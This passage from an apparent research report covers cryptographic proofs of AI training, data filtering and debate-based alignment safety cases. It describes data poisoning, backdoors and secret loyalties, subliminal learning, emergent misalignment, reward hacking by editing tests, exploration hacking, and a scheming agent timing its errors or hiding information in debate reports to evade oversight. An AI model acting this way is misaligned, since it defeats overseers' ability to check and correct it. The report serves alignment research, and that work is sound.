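The blueprint by Peigné and colleagues relies on hashes instead, as do the Merkle trees in replay audits. Large enough quantum computers are expected to solve the discrete logarithm problem, but there is no comparably powerful quantum attack on hashes. VeriLoRA also needs a secure hash function to generate the verifier's random numbers. Attested hardware has generally relied on elliptic curves, because Intel and AMD use them to sign attestation reports.

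Hash-based proofs need not be slower than proofs based on elliptic curves. When Xia and colleagues proved the same section of a language model both ways, the hash-based proof took about a third less time to produce and 60 per cent less time to check, but it was seven times larger. The two versions also used different number systems, which may explain part of the gap. They found no hash-based system that could handle a full large language model.

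On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. They did not name any algorithms, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods.

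The statement gives some reason to suspect elliptic curves, though it does not show that they are broken or that any proof of training is invalid. The companies urge a faster move to the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which they say rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. Those standards are meant to replace older methods based on factoring or discrete logarithms, including elliptic curves, so the weaknesses may well lie somewhere in that group.

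Standard hash functions look safer, because NIST's post-quantum standards use the SHA-2 and SHA-3 families, and a serious weakness in either would probably have affected those standards. But the blueprint uses Poseidon for most of its commitments. Poseidon is a newer hash function designed to be efficient inside zero-knowledge proofs, and the NIST standards don't use it, so the same reasoning doesn't apply.

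The announcement also affects who can rely on these proofs. Soundness assumes that the prover cannot solve the underlying hard problem. Anthropic and OpenAI know which algorithms are weak, and such proofs might one day certify their own training runs. Nothing suggests that either would forge a proof, but until they name the algorithms, an outside verifier cannot confirm that an elliptic-curve proof from either company meets this assumption.

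People trust cryptography partly because attacks on it have failed for a long time, but that record is weaker evidence now that AI systems can also look for attacks. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

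A developer that wants its training records to remain credible should choose its commitment scheme more cautiously than its proof system. If the proof system fails, the developer can prove the same steps again with a better one, provided it has kept the data and weights. It cannot replace the commitment later, because the commitment has to date from the time of training. If someone can forge the original commitment, a new proof might describe a training run that the developer invented afterwards.

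## From verified training data to model behaviour

A developer that has committed to its training data can prove facts about that data without publishing it. For example, it can show that a particular document was not in the dataset, or that a filter checked every record. To use such a proof in an alignment case, the developer must also argue that a model trained on data with that property will behave well. Experiments since 2025 have given several reasons to doubt that it will.

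### What a developer can prove about a dataset

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a two-stage method called ZkAudit. The developer first publishes commitments to its dataset and weights, with a zero-knowledge proof that training on this dataset produced these weights. An auditor can then choose any function of the dataset, and the developer computes it privately and publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct. A photographer, for example, could find out whether a certain picture was in the data. The researchers built ZkAudit for image classifiers and simple recommender systems, not for language models.

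A developer can also use a Merkle tree to prove that a document is absent from the data. The developer sorts the records' hashes before building the tree, then reveals the two neighbouring hashes that the missing document's hash would fall between.

Other proofs concern proportions. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) covers proofs that a dataset has the required share of records with some attribute, such as the share of women in a set of personal records. *Laminator* (2024) gets a similar result with attested hardware, on which a protected program computes the share and signs it together with a hash of the dataset. Akgül and colleagues commit to a list of sources and licences, and prove that no source exceeded its quota in any pass through the data.

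Quotas could be especially useful for the imagined coding assistant, because limits on poisoning by contractors depend on how much each contractor supplied. The company could prove that no contractor account provided more than 1 per cent of the 100,000 examples, but not that two accounts belong to different people, because the data would not show who controls each account. Allen and colleagues describe a similar limit for web data, where a system can prove that a text came from a particular site but not that the text is true.

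### From "harmless" to "not flagged"

The function *F* has to be a program, and no program can decide exactly which texts are harmful, so the developer has to use a substitute, such as a list of forbidden words or a trained classifier. With a classifier, the claim that the data contain no harmful text becomes the claim that the classifier flagged nothing in the data, and the safety case has to account for the classifier's error rate.

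Suppose a dataset of 10 million documents includes 1,000 harmful ones, and a filter misses 2 per cent of those. The filter removes 980 and leaves 20. The developer can prove that it ran the filter on all 10 million documents and trained only on those that passed. But the proof would be just as valid if 20,000 harmful documents had passed, because it doesn't show how many the filter missed.

A miss rate of 2 per cent is realistic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of keywords to find biology texts relevant to biological weapons. In their tests, the list caught about 98 per cent of such texts, but only 44 to 58 per cent of the texts it flagged were relevant. It flagged 8.42 per cent of the documents in their main training set. At that rate, the developer in the example would discard about 842,000 documents to remove 980 relevant ones.

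A second-stage classifier can keep many of the harmless documents that the first stage flags, but a proof then has to cover the classifier too. In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, running the classifier took about 0.25 per cent of the computation used for training. If a zero-knowledge proof multiplies computation by a thousand, as it roughly does for training steps, proving that the classifier ran correctly would take about two and a half times as much computation as training. Using attested hardware or rerunning the filter on a random sample of documents would take much less computation.

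The miss rate is also only an average over the documents used to measure it. Most of the harmful test documents in *Deep Ignorance* were scientific papers or AI-written adaptations of them. An attacker can test documents on a similar filter first and plant only those that pass, so all 1,000 might get through. Even an attacker who can't do this could plant 12,500 documents and expect 250 to survive, which was enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

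If only 20 harmful documents remain, other guarantees might limit their effect. In a vote among separately trained models, for example, a lead of 41 votes withstands 20 changes to the data. This combination would make a strong argument if bad behaviour came only from bad documents.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in this form:

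1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies without seeing the instruction about the animal.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

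In one set of runs, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. The filter in step 2 makes no mistakes, so a developer could prove that the dataset contains only three-digit numbers, but the student would still acquire the preference. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

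Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA. When they tested the student without the system prompt used in training, only 12.9 per cent of its answers mentioned wolves.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect to be more general. They observed it when training all the weights of a 160-million-weight model, and also between models that differed in starting weights, data, size or design. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unmodified model:

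| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

The risk is therefore greatest when teacher and student are closely related, as they may be when a company trains a model on text from one of its earlier models.

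To locate the signal, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies, which destroyed any pattern within a list. Between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect survived in models with 160 million weights, and 5 to 36 per cent in models with a billion. To that extent, the preference came from the frequencies across the whole dataset, so no check of individual records could find it. A proof about proportions could cover those frequencies, but an auditor would first have to know which ones to examine and what they should be.

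Other researchers traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that leaving these out of training mostly removes the effect. Finding them requires comparing the teacher with others that have different traits. Another defence, similar to the voting methods, combines several datasets for the same task so that a trait carried by a minority of them does not show in the output. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that this doesn't stop a model from learning the trait from any one dataset.

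In some training methods, the teacher writes none of the text. Askin and colleagues had students write their own replies, while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it gave to each token. Misalignment passed to the students more strongly than when they trained on the teacher's own replies.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the channel further, to a single score for each reply. The students wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge model that had been given a favourite animal scored them. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, and one that Kim and Choi give as an example changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7 per cent. They also report that when judges liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, these dispositions reached the students' answers.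 A proof about the training text would not cover the judge's influence, which is in the scores.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues discovered a different problem, emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

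A filter could remove these examples only if the developer had thought to look for insecure code or risky investments. A filter for hateful or violent text would let them through.

Mixing bad training examples with good ones can hide the resulting misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard test questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of its fine-tuning data was insecure code. But when the system prompt required answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, a model trained on 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. Some misalignment remained at 5 per cent insecure code. Even 5 per cent is far more than 20 documents in 10 million, so the result does not show that the documents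 a filter misses would have the same effect. It does mean good results on standard tests are weak evidence that a filter removed everything important.

The data in these experiments were recognisably bad, but Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, used only examples that an AI judge had found acceptable. One set was about choosing animals by sex, which is normal in breeding. Four models fine-tuned on it applied similar reasoning to people. Their rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent. The change barely showed on general alignment tests. Adding general safety examples to the data did not reliably help, but adding good examples about the affected subject did.

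Bakman and colleagues designed the training examples and test questions to be easy to confuse, so ordinary data would probably have a weaker effect, though they report some effect in an existing public dataset. The result is awkward for a safety case because the classifier made no error. Every record was acceptable in its own context, and a proof that the classifier had flagged nothing would have been true and, in the ordinary sense, fair.

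Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, studied records of AI agents using tools. An AI model generated the records, some of which included harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's program. Dixit then had the harmful actions removed, fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight model on each version, and measured how often it leaked confidential information in a test scenario:

| Fine-tuning data | Leaking rate |
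|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Records generated as harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made practically no difference, but generating harmless records from the start did. Dixit tested one model and used a single prompt for the leaking scenario, so the gap between 24.6 and 15.5 per cent needs to be replicated. If it is, developers should record where their synthetic data came from as well as what it contains. Attested hardware could help by signing a statement of which model generated each record and under what instructions.

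### Where filtering has worked

Filtering has worked much better for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the documents their filters had flagged. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant biology, where guessing gives 25 per cent, filtering lowered accuracy from 43 per cent to between 34 and 37. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, accuracy fell from 36 per cent to between 24 and 27, about chance. Filtering hardly affected their general knowledge. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, although they could still use information supplied in a prompt.

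This result held despite the 2 per cent that the filter missed. Specific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model that sees few of those documents learns few of the facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, are different because a model can show them without precise knowledge. They cite two studies in which models trained on data filtered for harmful text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. If they are right, proofs about filtering mainly support arguments that a model is unable to cause harm, which Clymer and colleagues distinguish from arguments that it can be trusted.

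Filtering training data can still change some of a model's tendencies. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models of the same size on different amounts of text about AI, then asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31 per cent. Keeping that text and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, equal to about 1 per cent of the data, lowered it to 9 per cent. The added documents described situations like those in the questions, but the rate also fell from 40 to 6 per cent on a separate set of questions for which nobody had written documents.

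Much of the benefit survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34 per cent for ordinary data and 9 per cent with the added documents. But the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI had been the worst before this later training and ended up better than the one trained on ordinary data. So a proof that a dataset contains no such stories would not reliably show which model will behave better. The test measured choices between two written options, not what the models would do as agents.

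A better choice of *F* might strengthen the link between data and behaviour. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict which records will make a model misaligned, whether or not they look harmful. The researchers used the method to filter a public collection of chat data that had already passed OpenAI's own fine-tuning filter. Across four models, training on the data it filtered added the least misalignment of the methods compared, though an ordinary classifier tied with it on one model. A developer could commit to a forecaster like this and prove that it ran on every record. The forecaster's accuracy would still have to be measured empirically, but its error rate would concern the model's behaviour rather than whether the text looks harmful.

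### Influence spread over the whole dataset

Limits on poisoning apply when a few records cause the bad behaviour, but in emergent misalignment the cause is spread across many records. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45 per cent of its test answers misaligned. They then estimated each example's influence, removed some of the data and trained again. Removing a random 20 per cent had almost no effect. Removing the most influential 20 per cent, about 1,180 examples, lowered the rate only to 40 per cent. Training on a random 5 per cent, about 295 examples, produced roughly the same rate as the full dataset.

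Differential privacy or voting could well support a true certificate that replacing any ten of these examples would make little difference, but the model would be misaligned with or without those ten. The more evenly the records in a dataset contribute to a bad habit, the easier it is to certify that no small group of them causes it.

The same difficulty arises when a model learns a goal from its rewards. Suppose the company trains its coding assistant by reinforcement learning on a million programming tasks and rewards it whenever the tests pass. In 3 per cent of the tasks, the assistant gets the reward by editing the tests instead of fixing the code. It may learn to satisfy whoever is checking by any means that works. Nobody planted those 30,000 episodes, and anyone who checked a record of the training run would find that the declared reward rule was applied correctly in each one.

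Even if differential privacy limited each episode to an ε of 0.001, far stricter than in any of the language models discussed so far, the bound for 30,000 episodes would allow a probability to grow by a factor of about ten trillion. Finding and deleting the episodes might not help either. Askin and colleagues cite work on production training in which filtering out such reward hacking did not remove the resulting misalignment.

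When an outsider tampers with the training data, the natural comparison is with the model that would have resulted without the planted records. A model that learned a goal from the reward signal as a whole would have to be compared with one trained on a different reward signal, and no bound on a handful of records applies to that comparison.

### Tampering and secret loyalties

A defender of these bounds can reply that tampering is itself an alignment problem. A model with a planted backdoor does not do what its developers and users intend, and Anthropic's argument of August 2026 includes a separate claim about deliberately engineered misalignment. One serious form is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person, company or government. For instance, an employee might add training examples that teach the coding assistant to leave security holes only that employee knows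 how to use.

The bounds suit this threat well because an employee acting in secret may be able to change only a few records, and the model that honest training would have produced is a clear baseline for comparison. The starting probability in the differential privacy bound is also easier to defend, because honest training might quite often produce a model that hides its mistakes but would hardly ever produce one loyal to a particular employee.

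The protection the bounds give depends on the insider's position. They can cover an employee who can alter ten examples. But an employee who chooses the judge model for reinforcement learning can affect every score in the run, as the judges did in Kim and Choi's experiments, and one who controls a teacher model might spread a preference through thousands of records that look harmless. To guard against the last two, the company would need evidence about where the judge and the teacher came from and who could change them. A record showing that it used the declared judge would not be enough if that judge already had the loyalty.

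Commitments to the data also allow new checks after training, provided the company keeps the data. ZkAudit lets an auditor choose a new function *F* at that stage. If researchers later discover which patterns carry a hidden loyalty, the company can check an old dataset for them and prove the result without revealing the data. An insider who planted a loyalty would therefore have to get past filters developed after the model was trained.

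## A theorem inside an alignment argument: the debate safety case

A proof about a training run or its data does not show what the model learns from its rewards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, builds an alignment argument around a theorem that addresses this question. They write that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they leave some of the evidence blank. The sketch is still the fullest published example of how a proof could fit into a case for alignment.

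### Debate as a training game

When developers train a model by reward, somebody has to decide which outputs to reward. People may be unable to do this once models produce work that even experts struggle to check. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a person decides which one won, and the training process rewards the winner.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. A second model objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first model defends the function step by step, until the two disagree only about which version of a library the company has installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

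In the 2025 sketch, a slightly superhuman agent does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research with false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. During this work, the company continues to use debate to judge the agent's actions and regularly retrains the agent on the verdicts. A "checker" version of the model also debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

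The argument makes four main claims, in which being honest simply means giving correct answers:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not rise above a somewhat higher fraction, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

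The theorem mainly supports claim 2. Superhuman work can't be checked against known correct answers, so Buhl and colleagues compare the agent's answers with those of an imaginary procedure, *M*, which explores every possible argument and counter-argument and has simulated human judges settle every branch. Running *M* would take far too much computing power. A proof can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, but not that *M*'s answers are true. For claim 1, theory should also show that debaters with realistic computing power can play the equilibrium strategies. The rest of the argument depends on how training turns out, how good the judges are and how the company runs the data centre.

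### Obfuscated arguments

Earlier forms of debate had a flaw, the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But finding a false one would require factoring the number, which is infeasible. The honest debater has to pick a range to challenge, will probably pick one that contains no factor, and will then lose.

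Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
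4. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the prover splits it in turn. The prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities contradict the old one in the direction it predicted.
5. At the last level, a person judges a small claim directly, and the prover gains points if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error.

In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. The prover can't do better than guess either, so it can't reliably point to a wrong probability and gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

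Some true arguments also fail. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *e*, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ*e*. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug. If 66 of them do, ρ is about 4, because 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If only 50 do, one error is enough, and ρ is 50. A mathematical proof with 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such proofs to a proof checker and using debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

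### What the theorem guarantees, and how closely its conditions must hold

The main result concerns an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. In every such equilibrium, if the conditions hold,

P(the prover's answer is correct) > 1 − 5ε,

where the probability is over questions drawn from a fixed source. (This ε is a parameter of the theorem, and 5ε plays the part of ε′ in the safety case.) The prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument, and the argument must be ρ-stable. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, where *d* is the number of levels in the debate. The players' strategies must also come within that same margin of the best payoff available to them.

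The margin is tiny even for modest debates. With ρ = 4, five levels and a target error rate of one in 10,000, ε is 0.00002 and the margin is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The prover would then need a stable argument on all but at most about one question in 200 million, and training would have to bring the players within five billionths of a point of their best payoffs, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The estimator may also need a great deal of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the amount as comparable to the prover's, but their bound on the estimator's size contains the inverse square of the margin, which is about 4 × 10¹⁶ in this example. A much smaller estimator might work well enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

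The main theorem in an earlier preprint of the proof was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the error, and the current version dates from July 2026. When Buhl and colleagues published their sketch, the protocol was still "forthcoming". A company that had built a safety case on the earlier preprint would have relied on an invalid proof.

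### Protocols with weaker assumptions

Later work has removed some of these conditions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. Her opponent, Bob, either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities given by a formula. If Alice is lying, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level.

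With ρ = 4 and five levels, a single debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1 in 1,024, so about 7,000 debates would expose it with 99.9 per cent probability. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking them all would take about 9.5 billion judgements. This guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas the earlier theorem holds only on average. Honest play is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better, so the dependence on stability is not specific to one design.

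Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate needs one of the two models to argue for the truth. They show how to check a single untrusted model without an opponent, provided the conclusion would stay the same if a small share of the human answers were wrong. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by repeatedly restoring the model to a saved state, so that it answers each question without knowing what else the checker asked. In a test with an image classifier in place of a human judge, the checker needed a median of about 76 judgements to verify computations containing up to 67 million. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the rewinding doesn't reset. Both methods also require someone to specify in advance exactly how the judgements combine into an answer, which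 is difficult for open-ended research.

A company might want to convince an outsider that its model's work passed such a check without revealing the confidential data behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can do this for every computation that relies on an outside judge, and extends the result to debate. In one of the paper's examples, a company claims that a secret molecule passes a set of laboratory tests. To confirm a result with the laboratory, an outsider has to say which molecule to test, so the molecule can't stay secret.

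The problem disappears if the judge signs every answer with a cryptographic key. The company can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed answers supporting its claim, and the outsider never has to consult the judge. For a debate safety case, human judges could sign their verdicts as they give them. The outsider would have to trust that the judges signed only genuine verdicts, and a signed verdict could still be mistaken.

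### Does training get there?

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most relevant training experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that argued against each solution. This game had no subclaims or probability estimates, so the prover-estimator theorem does not cover it.

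Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, nearly all its solutions included text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy was falling. With the critic, these tricks did not appear and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent for a model rewarded directly for correct answers.

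Kenton and colleagues tested whether training had settled by matching each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. After about 40 per cent of training, neither side was consistently improving. This is good evidence that training had stopped making progress. However, a very different strategy might still have won, and win rates are far too coarse to detect a margin of billionths. The model was still wrong on about a quarter of the problems, so it did not meet the condition that the prover knows the answers.

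A misaligned model might also deliberately avoid better strategies during training so that they are never reinforced, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee" against it and write that nobody currently knows how to get one. Kenton and colleagues tried instructing the model to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction. They consider this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to overcome than a learned goal. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to hold back, and these models resisted reinforcement learning. Monitoring could detect them, but their strategies were simple.

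Holding back is a particular problem when the same model plays both prover and estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell whether training has worked from the prover's average payoff, because a strong estimator would keep a dishonest prover's payoff low. But if the estimator deliberately played badly, a dishonest prover could earn a high payoff and training would appear to have worked. Buhl and colleagues propose freezing the prover and training the estimator further to see whether the prover's payoff falls. That test would be more convincing with an estimator trained from a different model, which would be less likely to cooperate with the prover.

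### Are the judges good enough?

The theorem holds for any judge, so if the judge always preferred longer arguments, an answer would count as "correct" when that judge's verdicts supported it. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training, so the danger is systematic mistakes. They also plan to use a model that simulates human judgement, which could add its own mistakes.

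In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing a single adviser argue for one answer brought no improvement. The starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy after the debate was still only 7.6 percentage points better than guessing. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3 per cent.

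The results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, although that drop could be due to chance. According to Kenton and colleagues, another study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), found that debate between models not trained to debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

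*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence of systematic error. In the study, 369 people read debates about detective puzzles. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick would probably have a smaller effect. But training applies the same kind of selection much more strongly, because it rewards whatever sways the judge.

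When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but they stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. In a separate test, the critic was rewarded for persuading the judge of the true verdict, and it improved only slowly. This is a bad sign for a method that relies on truth being easier to defend.

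The structure of the debate can mislead even a careful judge. In prover-estimator debate, the human judge sees only the last small claim, so a prover could use "significant" to mean "large" in one subclaim and "unlikely to be chance" in another without the judge ever seeing both. Buhl and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Better judging may at least be practical, because *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves, for an idealised form of debate, that a judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript.

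### A thousand errors

If all these premises hold, the error rate is one in 10,000, and the agent makes 10 million decisions in a year, the bound allows 1,000 errors. Because the bound is an average, it doesn't limit which decisions are errors.

Buhl and colleagues deal with this by assuming that every error is as harmful as the agent can make it. They ask how many bad actions, *Z*, the agent would need to take to sabotage a paper without getting caught, and propose comparing *Z* with the number of errors expected in one run of the data centre. Continued training is supposed to keep the error rate down, and resetting the data centre between runs to stop errors from accumulating.

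The comparison can be badly misleading. Suppose the year consists of 500 runs with 20,000 decisions each, and *Z* is 20. The average is two errors per run. If errors were independent, the chance of 20 or more in a particular run would be less than one in a trillion. But a scheming agent could make no errors in 450 runs and 20 in each of the other 50. It would make 1,000 errors in total, stay within the bound and sabotage a tenth of the papers. The expected number of errors is therefore reassuring only if the agent cannot choose when to err, which is hard to assume about an agent that might be misaligned.

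Retraining and the checker make this harder for the agent, but both rely on debate to recognise errors. If the judges have a blind spot, ten debates about the same paper may all miss the same flaw. The data centre also has to be as isolated as the company believes. The machines in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations were less isolated than believed.

An agent can do harm without making any errors. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can pursue a second aim while still winning with a correct answer. They study an earlier protocol in which a debater reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. The debater can shade its reports within that tolerance to pass on information about an unrelated question, and the total amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A dishonest trainer can exploit the tolerance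 in a replay audit in much the same way. Holland and colleagues propose looking for persistent deviations over several rounds, which reduces how much information the debater can pass on but does not eliminate the problem. A research agent might likewise write papers that contain no false statements but steer the company towards a worse plan.

The whole argument fails if a single decision can be catastrophic. Meeting the yearly limit of one in ten million in the 2024 sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues would then require an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴, ten billion times lower than in the example. With the same ρ and number of levels, the margins in the prover-estimator theorem would shrink by the same factor.

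Buhl and colleagues accept that the sketch does not cover such cases. They suggest using debate to screen many candidate actions before the agent takes one, and hope that people will be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones. Researchers could test this by having a model hide errors of different severity in research papers and measuring which ones get past the judges. The test would mean little unless the model tried hardest to hide the most severe errors.

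## How verified components have failed in other software

The debate sketch combines a theorem with premises that nobody has yet tested in use. Software engineers have decades of experience with such combinations. They use formal verification to prove that part of a program meets its specification, then run that part alongside unverified code. Several teams have searched such systems for bugs, so there is a record of how well the verified parts held up and where the systems still failed.

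### How reliable the proved parts became

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. A bug in the compiler can make a correct program give wrong answers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. Csmith does not determine what a program should output, so the researchers ran each program through several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers.

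One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith exposed six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the front end, an early stage that the proof did not cover. In the middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster, Csmith found bugs in every compiler except CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's newest version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time.

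*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a similar contrast. A distributed system keeps copies of data on several machines and has to keep them consistent when machines crash or messages go missing. The protocols for doing this are very hard to implement. In more than eight months studying three verified systems (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar), the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, so the totals are not directly comparable.

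Those 12 were about 2 per cent of the roughly 550 reports in the sample, so a perfect proof of the protocol would have left nearly all the known bugs in place. About 70 per cent of the reports concerned data storage and management tools.

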